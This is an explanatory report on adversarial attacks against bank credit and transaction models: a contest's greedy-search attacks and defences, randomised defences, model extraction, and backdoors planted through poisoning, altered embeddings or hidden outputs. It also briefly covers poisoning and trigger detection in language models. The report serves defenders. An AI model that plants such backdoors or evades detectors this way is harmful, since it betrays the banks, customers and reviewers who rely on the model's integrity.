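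An attack's score was the amount by which it lowered the model's ROC AUC. A defence's score was the harmonic mean of the model's ROC AUC on untouched histories and on attacked ones:

H = 2 / (1/A_clean + 1/A_attacked)

The harmonic mean of a model's scores on clean and attacked data stays close to the smaller score. A model that scores 0.74 on clean data and 0.38 under attack gets 0.50, while a model that scores 0.70 on both gets 0.70. Defenders therefore gained little from high accuracy on clean data if it fell sharply under attack.

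The organisers also published a simple attack and a simple defence for contestants to beat. For the attack, they picked a customer with an extreme score from each class and put that customer's last ten transactions into the histories of customers from the other class. This hardly affected the network's ROC AUC, which stayed at about 0.69. For the defence, they drew nine random samples of 90% of the transactions in each history, ran the network on each sample and averaged the scores.

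The open phase was a white-box test, in which attackers had the network itself. The ten best teams in each track then competed in two tournaments, one midway through the contest and one at the end. Every team entered two solutions, which made 400 pairings of attack and defence. The attackers received new histories and had 24 hours to return altered versions, which the organisers ran through the defenders' models. The attackers could neither see nor query those models. After the first tournament, the organisers stopped counting pairings in which a team's attack was run against its own defence.

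### A greedy search for the most damaging changes

Most attackers relied on brute-force search. The best attack was a greedy search, which makes changes one at a time, choosing whichever helps most at each step. Zaytsev and colleagues describe it as a variation on the 2021 sampling attack. The attacker needs a substitute model to score candidates.

In each round, the attacker generates many versions of the history that differ from the current one in a single transaction. The substitute model scores all of them, and the attacker keeps the ones that lower the score most. After ten rounds, the history contains ten changes, the maximum allowed.

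To see how one round of attack and defense leads to the next, suppose the substitute model estimates a customer's risk of default at 0.40 and the attacker is allowed two changes.

| Candidate change | Risk if made first | Risk if made after change B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.31 | (already made) |
| C | 0.39 | 0.27 |

The attacker makes change B in the first round and change C in the second, which brings the risk down to 0.27. Changes A and C together might have lowered it to 0.15, but a greedy search that keeps only the best option never tries that pair. The winning attack was less likely to miss such pairs because it carried the top 100 options into the next round.

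The search covers only a small fraction of the possible changes. With 300 transactions and about 1,000 merchant categories, there are about 300,000 ways to change a single code, not counting changes to the amounts. Zaytsev and colleagues say that 1,000 candidates per round is usual and that the winning attack used 10,000. They found that using more candidates made an attack stronger even when the substitute model was quite unlike the target.

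The winner's choice of substitute mattered in the tournament because the attackers did not know the target models. The attack picked at random, with equal probability, between the organisers' GRU and a set of 100 gradient boosting models, each trained on a different selection of summary figures computed from merchant codes and amounts. Each of these models predicted default much less accurately than the GRU, but Zaytsev and colleagues report that this did not affect the quality of the attack. A change that lowers the score of many varied models has a better chance of lowering the score of a model the attacker has never seen.

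The histories that contestants altered had no labels showing who had defaulted. To damage the ranking, teams had to guess this from the histories and push likely defaulters below likely payers. As in the 2021 study, part of an attack's score came from making honest customers look risky, which a real borrower has no reason to do.

### Results with the model in hand and without it

In the open phase, the best attack lowered the network's ROC AUC from about 0.69 to about 0.25. (The 2023 version of the paper gives rougher figures, from 0.6 to 0.2.) An attacker who could set every customer's score could rank the customers with a separate predictor and reverse the order, which would give the network a ROC AUC of 1 − a, where a is the predictor's ROC AUC. The best models in the contest reached about 0.75 on clean data, so 0.25 was about the lowest ROC AUC an attacker could achieve. Changing ten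 transactions in 300 therefore seems to have given the winning attackers almost complete control over the network's output.

The attacks did far less damage in the tournament. On the Data Fusion Contest's final leaderboard, the best attack lowered the ROC AUC of the defended models by 0.057 on average, and the tenth-best by 0.017. The average for the ten finalists was 0.033, so the fall of about 0.05 that Zaytsev and colleagues report describes the stronger attacks. Alexander Dudin, who won the attack track, is a co-author of their paper. Among the defenders, the best harmonic mean was 0.70 and the tenth-best was 0.61. The team that won the defence track came last of the ten finalists in attack.

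Zaytsev and colleagues conclude from the attackers' progress in the open phase that a leaked model could be useless within about two weeks, so a bank should act quickly after a leak. Two weeks is better treated as an upper limit, because the attackers spent much of that time learning an unfamiliar task. In the researchers' own experiments, a gradient attack already published in 2021 also lowers the same network's ROC AUC to 0.33.

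AI agents may shorten the time further. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether agents could break published defences of image classifiers, given each defence's paper and code. The best agent in the March 2025 preprint broke 21% of the defences taken from real research code. In the conference version later that year, a combination of agents broke 37%. Agents have improved greatly since then, and a small, undefended recurrent network is an easier target.

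### Six models, attacked in several ways

After the contest, Zaytsev and colleagues rebuilt the leading solutions and attacked six models under the same limit of ten changes. The table gives each model's ROC AUC, so a low number means a successful attack. The last four columns name the substitute the attacker used.

| Model under attack | No attack | Ten random changes | Search with the plain network | Gradient attack with the plain network | Search with the single boosting model | Search with the winner's boosting ensemble |
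|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Averaged network | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Single boosting model | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Two boosting models | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Five boosting models | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Boosting models with filter | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

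The performance of the plain network, the organisers' GRU, collapsed when the attacker used the network itself to design the attack, and the gradient attack did more damage than the greedy search. Attacks designed with boosting models did barely more damage than ten random changes.

The averaged network is the organisers' simple defence. The 2023 version of the paper adds that the defence shuffled each random sample as well as dropping a tenth of the transactions. The shuffling probably provided most of the protection. A random 90% of a history still contains nine of the ten altered transactions on average, so dropping transactions cannot explain why the averaged network kept a ROC AUC of 0.70 under a search that cut the plain one to 0.40. The position of a transaction matters in a recurrent network, and shuffling moves the attacker's changes out of the positions where they had the most effect.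 The averaged network was also slightly better than the plain one on clean data. Zaytsev and colleagues infer that the order of the transactions can be safely ignored for this task.

The boosting models started from about 400 summary figures. Because labelled data were scarce, the researchers trained the single boosting model to reproduce the averaged network's outputs, a technique called distillation. Attacks built on the plain network hardly affected this model, even though it had learned indirectly from that network. But a greedy search that used the boosting model itself cut its ROC AUC from 0.74 to 0.38. Gradient boosting is therefore about as fragile as the plain network once an attacker has access to the model. In the contest, it benefited because the attackers had a different kind of model.

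Combining boosting models helped somewhat. A pair made up of the single model and another trained with different software on the same figures still fell to a ROC AUC of 0.43 when the attacker had only the first model. A group of five added three models that used no information the attackers could alter. Those three carried three-quarters of the total weight, yet the group's ROC AUC fell to 0.53, evidently because the predictions of the two manipulated models varied more widely than those of the other three. The information attackers could not alter was also less predictive of default, and a model that used only that information had a ROC AUC of 0.69 on one half of the test data and 0.63 on the other.

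The winning defence added a filter, also a gradient boosting model, to the boosting ensemble. The filter examines transactions one at a time, estimates whether an attacker planted each one, and removes suspicious ones before the main model computes its score. The team trained it on examples from several attacks. With the filter, the ROC AUC was 0.75 on clean data and at least 0.71 under every reported attack.

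Errors by such a filter should do less harm than errors by the 2021 detector, which labelled whole histories as attacked. If the filter wrongly removes 1% of a customer's transactions, the model still has 297 of 300, and no employee has to investigate an alert. The results on clean data support this for one half of the test data, where the ROC AUC was 0.753 with the filter and 0.752 without it. On the other half, the filtered model scored 0.720, slightly below the single boosting model's 0.728. Zaytsev and colleagues also tried three forms of adversarial training, which reduced performance on clean data.

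The researchers also ran searches that followed the average score of two substitutes, to try to fool both kinds of model. Combining the plain network with the single boosting model cut the boosting model to 0.38 but left the network at 0.67. When they replaced the single boosting model with the winner's boosting ensemble, the network fell to 0.44 and the boosting model only to 0.67. The average depends more on whichever substitute reacts more strongly, so most of the ten changes seem to have been used against one of them. In the row for two boosting models, the figures for these attacks (0.73 and 0.43) show the opposite pattern to those of the related models, and the researchers may have swapped them by mistake.

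### The same attacks on a churn model

Zaytsev and colleagues repeated the tests on data from an earlier competition to predict which customers would leave a bank. About half of the customers left. Their histories average 100 transactions and some contain only one, so the researchers allowed three or five changes instead of ten. The table shows ROC AUC as given in the 2024 version.

| Model under attack | No attack | Search with the plain network, 3 changes | Search with the plain network, 5 changes | Search with the single boosting model, 3 changes | Search with the single boosting model, 5 changes |
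|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Averaged network | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Single boosting model | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Several boosting models | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Boosting models with filter | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Altering three transactions was enough to make the plain network perform worse than guessing. As with the default data, each unprotected model failed when the attacker had access to it, and the filter was the most effective defense.

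Averaging protected the network much less here, so a bank that relied on the default results alone would have overrated this defence. A search that ignored the random sampling still cut the averaged network's ROC AUC from 0.76 to 0.59. Short histories may be the reason, because five changes can rewrite half of a ten-event history, and shuffling cannot hide that.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because they differ between versions of the paper. The same five-change search cut the combined boosting models' score to 0.59 in the 2023 version by Zaytsev and colleagues, but only to 0.72 in the revision. The 2023 churn table has no row for the filter, so the filter's results on this task come only from the revision.

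### A power that customers do not have

The attackers in the contest rewrote records that the bank already held. According to the rules page, contestants "even more mysteriously have the ability to partially modify the transaction data". An employee with access to the bank's data feed or a criminal who had broken into it could do this, but a borrower could not.

Rewriting a transaction inserts a purchase that looks good to the model and erases one that may look bad. A borrower can only add purchases. Ten new purchases would push the ten oldest events out of a 300-event window, but the borrower could not choose to erase last week's cash withdrawal. The contest therefore probably overstates what ten purchases would achieve, although a borrower with enough time and money could make more than ten. In the 2021 study, attacks that could only append events did as much damage as attacks that replaced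 them, so the difference may be small for recurrent networks. Nobody has tested this difference for boosting models that use sums and averages.

In another respect the rules helped the defenders. Contestants could not change times or currencies, and the winning team built models on figures that no contestant could alter. A real customer decides when to shop and can often choose the currency, so a bank could not rely on those figures being safe from attack. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) set a more realistic limit for loan applications. They attacked models trained on data from the lending platform Lending Club, changing only details that an applicant can influence. Their models used application forms, which give an attacker far fewer values to change than a history of 300 purchases.

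The filter's task would also change outside the contest. The altered records in the contest were false, so removing them made the transaction history more accurate. A borrower who buys things to look reliable really makes those purchases, so the filter would be removing genuine transactions because they resemble ones that attackers favour. It could still work, but it would sometimes discard the honest purchases of other customers who shop in the same places.

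### An attacker who knows about the filter

Zaytsev and colleagues report no attacks aimed at the filter. The attackers' substitute models were the plain network, the averaged network and various boosting models, and none included the filter's output. The lowest figure, 0.71, is therefore the filter's result against attacks that were not designed to evade it.

Security researchers call an attacker who takes the defence into account an adaptive attacker. A greedy search is easy to adapt because it needs no gradient. The attacker would score only candidates that a copy of the filter accepts. Someone without the real filter could train an imitation, since the filter takes single transactions as input and was trained on attacks much like the attacker's own. The defence would then work only if the transactions that the filter accepts can't move the main model's score much. That may be true, because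 the purchases that influence a model most could be the ones that look strange. Finding out would take one more experiment.

Experience with images is discouraging for defenders. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting adversarial images. Several failed even against attacks that ignored the detector, and all ten failed when the attack objective included it. Carlini and Wagner concluded that adversarial images lack the intrinsic differences from natural ones that the methods relied on.

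The closest evidence for sequences is a 2025 attack on time series by Sokerin and colleagues, which lowers the scores of a classifier and a detector together. They measured concealment as one minus the detector's F1 score (an average of the share of attacks it catches and the share of its alarms that are correct), and efficiency as one minus the classifier's F1 score. An ordinary gradient attack had a concealment of 0.24 and an efficiency of 0.86. Targeting the detector as well raised concealment to 0.88 and lowered efficiency only to 0.74. But the method worked poorly when the researchers built it into a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps the useful ones. The contest's greedy search is more like that black-box attack than a gradient attack, so the result is only partial evidence against the filter.

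A filter trained on known attacks may also miss new ones. Niewzwaag and colleagues trained credit models on adversarial examples from one attack and tested them on others. Protection carried over well between gradient-based attacks, but only weakly to attacks that add random noise to the inputs. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most even protection. The contest filter had the advantage of being trained on a mixture, but all the attacks in it followed the same rules and were designed to have the same effect.

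### Randomness as a defence

The averaged network is one of the defences that randomly change the input before the model processes it. An attacker can still tailor an attack without knowing which transactions the bank will drop or how it will shuffle them, because the attacker's changes only need to work on average, and averages are easy to estimate.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner set out the method in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Let t be a random transformation, such as dropping a tenth of a history, and f the model's output. The attacker optimises the expected output over all transformations, using the identity

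∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))].

Because the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, the attacker can draw a few dozen random transformations, compute the gradient for each and take the mean. Researchers call this expectation over transformation. A greedy search can likewise score each candidate on, say, 20 random samples of the history. With 1,000 candidates and ten rounds, that is 200,000 runs of a small network per customer, which a single computer can manage.

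Randomised defences look strong in tests because standard attacks compute the gradient for one random draw, and the bank then makes another. The attack fails, but the harmful input still exists. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) studied an image classifier that adds noise to copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines the predictions from several of its layers. Against a standard package of attacks, it classified 62% of the images in a common test set correctly. The researchers then strengthened the attack with known techniques. Accuracy fell to 54% with a longer gradient attack, 33% when they built the attack on a version with a simpler way of combining predictions, 28% when they averaged over the randomness, and 11% when they tuned the remaining settings.

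Zhang and colleagues also had to correct their first report because a programming error had allowed changes ten times larger than the test's rules permitted. They now recommend saving the finished adversarial examples and checking them with a separate program.

Averaging over a defence's randomness is not always enough to defeat it. Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and found that an attacker may also have to change the attack's objective. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) showed that systems that choose at random among several models had looked more robust than they were under ordinary gradient attacks, and that an attack designed for such systems broke them.

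A contest does not necessarily expose gaps in how a defence was tested. A defence based on random transformations of images came second in a 2017 competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) points out that the defence's designers had not tested it against an attacker who knew the transformations.

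Zaytsev and colleagues ran one gradient attack on the averaged network using the network itself, which is roughly the right kind of attack. It lowered the ROC AUC only from 0.71 to 0.70, an encouraging result for long histories. However, they report no greedy search with the averaged network as the substitute, which would be a stronger test. Greedy search had been the contestants' main method of attack.

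Randomness still helps somewhat against an attacker who can only send queries. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested the defence on image models against attackers who sent every query five or ten times and averaged the answers. This weakened the defence, but the defended models still did better than undefended ones. Repeating queries is also expensive when each one is a loan application or a card payment, though an attacker who holds a copy of the model can do it for free.

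Random deletion can even give a mathematical guarantee on how far an attack can move the score. *RS-Del* (2023) describes a sequence classifier that takes a vote over many randomly thinned copies of its input. In a simple version of the argument, the classifier deletes each transaction independently with probability q, and an attacker has altered k of them. With probability q^k, all the altered transactions disappear and the thinned copy is exactly what it would have been without the attack. The average of a score between 0 and 1 can therefore move by at most 1 − q^k. Keeping this limit small requires a q close to 1, which means deleting most of the transactions.

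If q is 0.1, roughly the rate in the contest, and k is 10, the bound is 1 − 0.1^10, which is practically 1. Dropping a tenth of the history may therefore confuse an attacker, but it cannot rule out a successful attack. To keep the possible change below 0.1, q must be about 0.99, which leaves around three of a customer's 300 transactions in each copy, and few models could predict default from so little data.

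### Hiding the model

Zaytsev and colleagues say that hiding the model is the most effective defence, ahead of the filter and gradient boosting. The contest results support this in one sense, because attackers did enormous damage to a model they had access to and little to models they had never seen.

The comparison mixes several causes, though. In the tournament, the targets were secret, but most of them were also boosting models instead of the recurrent network used in the open phase, and their designers had prepared them for attack. The table of six models separates these effects better. The single boosting model had a ROC AUC of 0.74. An attacker with that exact model cut it to 0.38, an attacker with a different set of boosting models cut it to 0.60, and an attacker with the recurrent network cut it only to 0.72. Secrecy protected the model much less when the attacker guessed the right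 family of model, and gradient boosting is an obvious guess for credit scoring.

Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography stated in 1883, is that a defence should hold up even if the attacker knows how it works. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply it to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. A defender may keep some information secret, as cryptographers do with keys, but the secret must be easy to replace and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the bank draws afresh for each prediction meet these conditions, provided the defence still works when the attacker knows how the bank draws them.

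A bank can change a leaked cryptographic key quickly, but replacing a leaked credit default model requires training, validation and approval. The new model would also learn the same task from mostly the same customers, so attacks built on the leaked model would probably still work to some degree. A bank that builds on an openly released banking model cannot keep the underlying network secret.

How well an attacker can copy a bank's model by querying it depends on what the bank reveals. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied hidden models of tabular data by sending queries and training a substitute on the answers. They spread some queries widely and placed others between pairs of inputs that the target had classified differently, halving the distance eight times to find where the decision changed. With at most 1,000 queries, their copies agreed with a logistic regression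 model on 92% of new inputs from one data set, but with a decision tree on only 50% of inputs from another. The attackers had a sample of similar data, knew the type of model and received a probability with each answer. The researchers did not test neural networks or gradient boosting.

An attacker can learn more about a credit model when the lender explains its decisions. A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected applicant what change in the application would have led to approval. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) uses such explanations to reconstruct tree-based models, and its test data include about 30,000 credit card customers with a record of who defaulted. Magara and colleagues point out that the method requires the service to search for explanations within a region that the attacker specifies, which real services rarely allow.

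An ordinary borrower cannot send 1,000 queries and usually gets only a yes or a no, so secrecy makes an attack harder for them. An employee, or a business partner with automated access to the scoring service, has a much better chance of success. A bank can keep its model private and still measure its robustness as though the model had leaked. By that measure, the contest's plain network scores 0.33 and its single boosting model 0.38. The filter will have no such score until someone attacks it directly.

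## Backdoors planted during training

The contest's attackers had to look for weaknesses in finished models, but someone who helps build a model, or who delivers it, can plant a weakness and keep the means of using it. Kovtun, Ermilova and colleagues (2023) did this to networks that classify bank customers by their purchases, in *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*. Zaytsev also worked on the study, with colleagues from Skoltech and the Moscow company Innotech. Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2024) then published it under the same title in a journal of the Russian Academy of Sciences.

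### Who could plant a backdoor

To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs access to the training data, the training run or the finished model file. Inside a bank, a data engineer could change records and labels, and someone who maintains the live system could replace an approved model with an altered copy. Fraudsters who can only add their own transactions have much less influence, because the bank sets the labels.

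A supplier that trains the whole model has the most freedom to plant a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that outsources its loan classifier to a dishonest company. The model passes the bank's accuracy tests. The company then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which tiny changes to their details will get the loan approved.

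Banks that train a model together through federated learning face a similar risk from each other. Each bank trains on its own customers' data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. *The Role of Federated Learning in Improving Financial Security* (2025) gives the example of a participant who teaches the joint fraud model to ignore activity on one account number. The encryption that keeps the banks' contributions private also hides tampered ones. Zeng and colleagues rank backdoors as the most serious poisoning threat to such models, because a backdoor can persist after the participant who planted it has left. The success rates they cite, from just over 80% to 92%, come from experiments on images.

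### Agreement with the approved model

A backdoor is concealed if the delivered model agrees with the approved one on ordinary customers and misjudges customers whose history ends in the trigger. Write f for the approved model, g for the delivered one, and x + t for a history x followed by the trigger t. The attacker wants

g(x) ≈ f(x) for ordinary histories x

g(x + t) = the label the attacker has chosen.

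Kovtun and colleagues chose the opposite of the true label and used a separate trigger for each class.

A bank with a clean model to compare against can test the first condition. The researchers ran both models on customers without triggers and computed two figures. One is the share of customers to whom both models give the same label. The other is Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how far the two models put customers in the same order:

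ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ d_i² / (n · (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of customers and d_i is the difference between customer i's places in the two orders. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. In this invented example, the models predict "will default" when their output is above 0.5.

| Customer | Approved model | Delivered model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.70 |
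| D | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Only D's label changes, so the models agree on four of the five customers, a rate of 0.8. B and C swap ranks, which makes the sum of squared rank differences 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Such a test can suggest that somebody has altered the model, but it can't identify the trigger, because ordinary histories don't contain it.

### Three designs

The simplest design poisons the training examples. The researchers picked 10% of the training histories at random, appended a trigger to each and reversed its label. The trigger was either one very rare merchant code or a pair of codes drawn at random. The network learned its normal task from the other 90% and the backdoor from the poisoned 10%. Pairs gave steadier results than rare codes, but in some runs the backdoor didn't work at all, mostly with the transformer on churn and the convolutional network on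 churn and age. The researchers also tried to bring the poisoned model closer to the clean one by penalising the squared difference between their probabilities, which helped only a little.

The second design starts from the approved model and changes only the embeddings of its two rarest codes, a total of 256 numbers (128 per embedding). The researchers froze all the other weights and trained these two embeddings on histories that ended in those codes. Few customers use the two codes, so the altered model gives nearly everybody the same score as the original. In the published version, the attacker needs access to the running system to swap in the altered embedding table when it is time to use the backdoor.

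The third design, which the researchers call a three-heads model, has hidden outputs. A transformer condenses the history into a vector, which feeds three final layers instead of the usual one. One layer makes the normal prediction and another makes the attacker's. The third, a detector, estimates whether the history contains the trigger, and its estimate determines which prediction the model returns. The researchers trained all three layers together, using the poisoned tenth of the data as the detector's examples of the trigger.

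### Results on churn, age and marital status

The churn set held 3,890 customers, the age set 29,862 and the marital status set 721,580. The researchers balanced each set so that half the customers belonged to each class. The networks received only merchant codes, in order. The four architectures were an LSTM, an LSTM with an attention layer (which weighs earlier events directly), a convolutional network and a transformer.

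The attack's success rate is the share of triggered histories that get the opposite of the true label. A model that is right 63% of the time already mislabels 37% of customers without any trigger, so the table shows the share of wrong labels before and after the researchers altered the rare codes and added the trigger.

| Architecture | Churn | Age | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.45 → 0.53 | 0.42 → 0.76 | 0.37 → 0.86 |
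| LSTM with attention | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.37 → 0.60 | 0.37 → 0.82 |
| Convolutional | 0.37 → 0.66 | 0.37 → 0.48 | 0.38 → 0.84 |
| Transformer | 0.36 → 0.67 | 0.36 → 0.65 | 0.37 → 0.84 |

The altered codes worked with every architecture on marital status, but they had little effect on the two LSTMs on churn or on the convolutional network on age. The marital status set is about 185 times the size of the churn set, so the two embeddings had far more examples to learn from, which may explain the difference. On customers without the trigger, the altered models' accuracy matched the originals' to three decimal places in all twelve cases.

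The hidden-output model was much more reliable than a transformer that the researchers poisoned in the simple way, using pairs of codes (see table).

| Measure | Churn | Age | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered cases misjudged by the hidden output | 0.989 | 0.948 | 0.999 |
| Accuracy of the trigger detector | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.997 |
| Same label as the clean model, simple poisoning | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
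| Same label as the clean model, hidden output | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Rank correlation with the clean model, simple poisoning | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Rank correlation with the clean model, hidden output | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

The first row describes the hidden output on its own. The complete model's success rate should be slightly lower, because the detector must also recognize the trigger. Kovtun and colleagues conclude that the design makes the model resemble a clean one much more closely. Their results support this on churn, but the gain was tiny on marital status, and on age the hidden-output model matched the clean model's labels less often than the simply poisoned one did. The published accuracy for ordinary customers in the marital status dataset is also doubtful, because the figures and their margins of error are identical to those for churn.

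In the LSTM with attention, the backdoor worked only when the trigger came at the end of the history, so the trigger purchases would have to be the customer's last before the bank's assessment. The trigger's position made almost no difference for the convolutional network.

### How far the results apply to banks

The clean models were 55% to 64% accurate on classes where guessing gives 50%, so a bank would be unlikely to use them. Many of their scores presumably lie near the decision threshold, where a trigger can easily change the prediction. In an accurate model, a backdoor would have to override real evidence. The hidden-output design could probably still do that, since it bypasses the normal prediction.

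Weak models also make the agreement test hard to interpret. Two models without backdoors, trained from different random starting points, would also disagree on some customers, but Kovtun and colleagues don't report how often. Without that figure, a bank can't tell whether 71% agreement on the age data is cause for concern. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) describes a stronger test that addresses this problem. An authority that knows the training data and method trains a pool of reference models and measures how far the suspect model is from them. A bank could do the same with a supplier's model if the supplier disclosed its data and method.

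Poisoning 10% of the marital status data means altering and relabelling the records of tens of thousands of customers, which would take extensive control of the bank's data. The attacker may need far fewer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that when language models were fine-tuned on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. Kovtun and colleagues varied the share only on the churn data, where the number rose with it, so their results can't show which of the two matters for transactions.

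Merchant codes were the only input, but Yeh and colleagues give Visa's model sixteen changing attributes per payment. More inputs make it harder for a customer to fool a model without a backdoor, but they give less protection against a dishonest supplier, who can train the model to respond to the trigger regardless of the other inputs. They also give the supplier more places to hide a trigger, such as a particular amount or time of day.

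### Provenance of data and weights

A bank can catch a swapped model without knowing anything about backdoors. When it approves a model, it computes and signs a cryptographic hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one digit of the file. The live system then refuses to load any file that doesn't match the signed hash. This check would catch the altered embeddings, which the agreement test would almost certainly miss.

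A signature doesn't protect against a backdoor that was in the model before the bank approved it. The bank also needs to know where the training data came from, who set or changed each label, and which training run produced the weights. It needs similar records for tabular foundation models, which take labelled example rows along with each question and need no training on the bank's data. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) plants a trigger through those example rows alone. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) recommends controlling who can change the rows, checking them for poison, and recording which rows each prediction used, in case somebody later deletes the evidence.

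According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the model-sharing site Hugging Face offers signing and automated scanning for models, but few people use them, and no standard integrity check works across platforms. The SafeTensors file format stops a model file from running malicious code when somebody opens it, but does not protect against backdoors in the model's weights.

A supplier could go further and prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss this remedy, which takes considerably more computation than training alone. The bank would also have to make sure that the numbers used as random in training were truly random, because one of the backdoors in their paper works by altering only those numbers.

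### Inspecting the structure

The hidden-output model has three final layers instead of the one the bank ordered, and a rule for choosing between them. Anyone who compares the delivered structure with the specification should find these additions, but people who only read through the model may miss them. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites a user study by Langford and colleagues in which 37% of professional reviewers noticed an injected component. An automated comparison would be more reliable, provided the bank runs it on the file in live use, because a compromised conversion tool can add components after the review.

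Some structural backdoors survive retraining. In another experiment, Langford and colleagues reset all the weights of an image classifier and retrained it on clean data. A backdoor built into the structure still worked 96% of the time, while the success rate of an ordinary one fell below 2%. The hidden-output model's backdoor is only partly structural. Its extra layers are built in, but its detector learned the trigger from data, so retraining on clean histories should leave the extra layers with no trigger signal to respond to.

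Childress and colleagues report that a scanner made by the security company Protect AI examined 4.47 million versions of public models and flagged 51,700 models for various problems, including parts that resemble structural backdoors. No public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger these apparent backdoors.

### Searching for the trigger

Triggers made of merchant codes are unusually easy to search for. The churn data contain 344 different codes, so there are 344² = 118,336 possible two-code triggers. A bank could append each one to 100 test histories and count the changed labels, which would take about 12 million runs of a small network. Three-code triggers would take about 4 billion runs, and triggers that also specified amounts would be even harder to find.

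The scan would raise false alarms, because networks without backdoors are also overly sensitive to particular purchases. In the 2021 study, one well-chosen purchase changed most predictions when the task was to predict age, although the network had no backdoor. The bank would have to run the same scan on reference models and look for codes that have a strong effect only in the delivered model.

If the bank has the weights of a trusted version, it may not need to run the suspect model. In the altered-embeddings design, subtracting one embedding table from the other would show changes only in the rows for the two trigger codes. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a related method for language models, which scores each word by how far its embedding has moved and then resets the outliers. Khilar's own method, for backdoors that leave the embeddings unchanged,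 measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each word, compared with the changes in a few clean models. On two language models, the top-ranked word was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. When Khilar, acting as the attacker, trained backdoored models to keep this measure low, the method failed on all eight, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

No amount of testing can rule out every backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a model that checks whether some digits of the input form a valid digital signature of the rest, and changes its answer if they do. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the model misbehaves, though someone inspecting the model itself could still find the checking mechanism. For two simple kinds of network, they also prove that no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even with access to the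 weights and training data. The signature method is hard to use on a history of merchant codes. One code out of 344 carries about 8 bits and a common type of signature has 512, so the customer would have to make about 60 prescribed purchases.

A bank can also try to disable a trigger that it can't find. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) proves that this is possible under certain assumptions about the data. Adding noise to the input can work too, but Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a supplier who knows the type of noise can design the backdoor to withstand it. For a recurrent network whose trigger has to come at the end of the sequence, the bank could score each history a second time without its most recent payments and investigate large differences between the two scores.

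### Backdoor detectors tested since 2025

The backdoor tests closest to banking use single payments rather than sequences. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) planted backdoors in models trained on five data sets, one of which holds 284,807 card payments described by 30 figures each. As the trigger, they computed one small shift to apply to every field, and they poisoned between 1% and 10% of the records. With 1% poisoned, all four kinds of model labelled at least 99.7% of triggered payments as fraud. One of the four was gradient boosting, although they had designed the trigger on a different kind of model. In the contest, such a mismatch had protected gradient boosting, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor, because the target model learns the trigger from its own training data.

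A thief wants the opposite result, for the model to label a fraud as legitimate. Tajalli and colleagues also report success rates above 99.8% for this, but the figures mean little because about 99.8% of the payments are already legitimate and the published definition of success does not exclude them.

Tajalli and colleagues then tested several defences:

- Spectral Signatures, which looks for training records with unusual internal representations, failed in more than 75% of cases, even though the researchers told it the share of poisoned records.
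- Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, and Beatrix, which looks for unusual correlations inside the network, detected nothing.
- Isolation Forest, a common outlier detector, found none of the 520 poisoned records in a set of census data.
- Pruning 90% of the neurons in certain layers and then retraining briefly removed the card-payment backdoor from one transformer (success fell to 0.15%) but left it at 91% in another.

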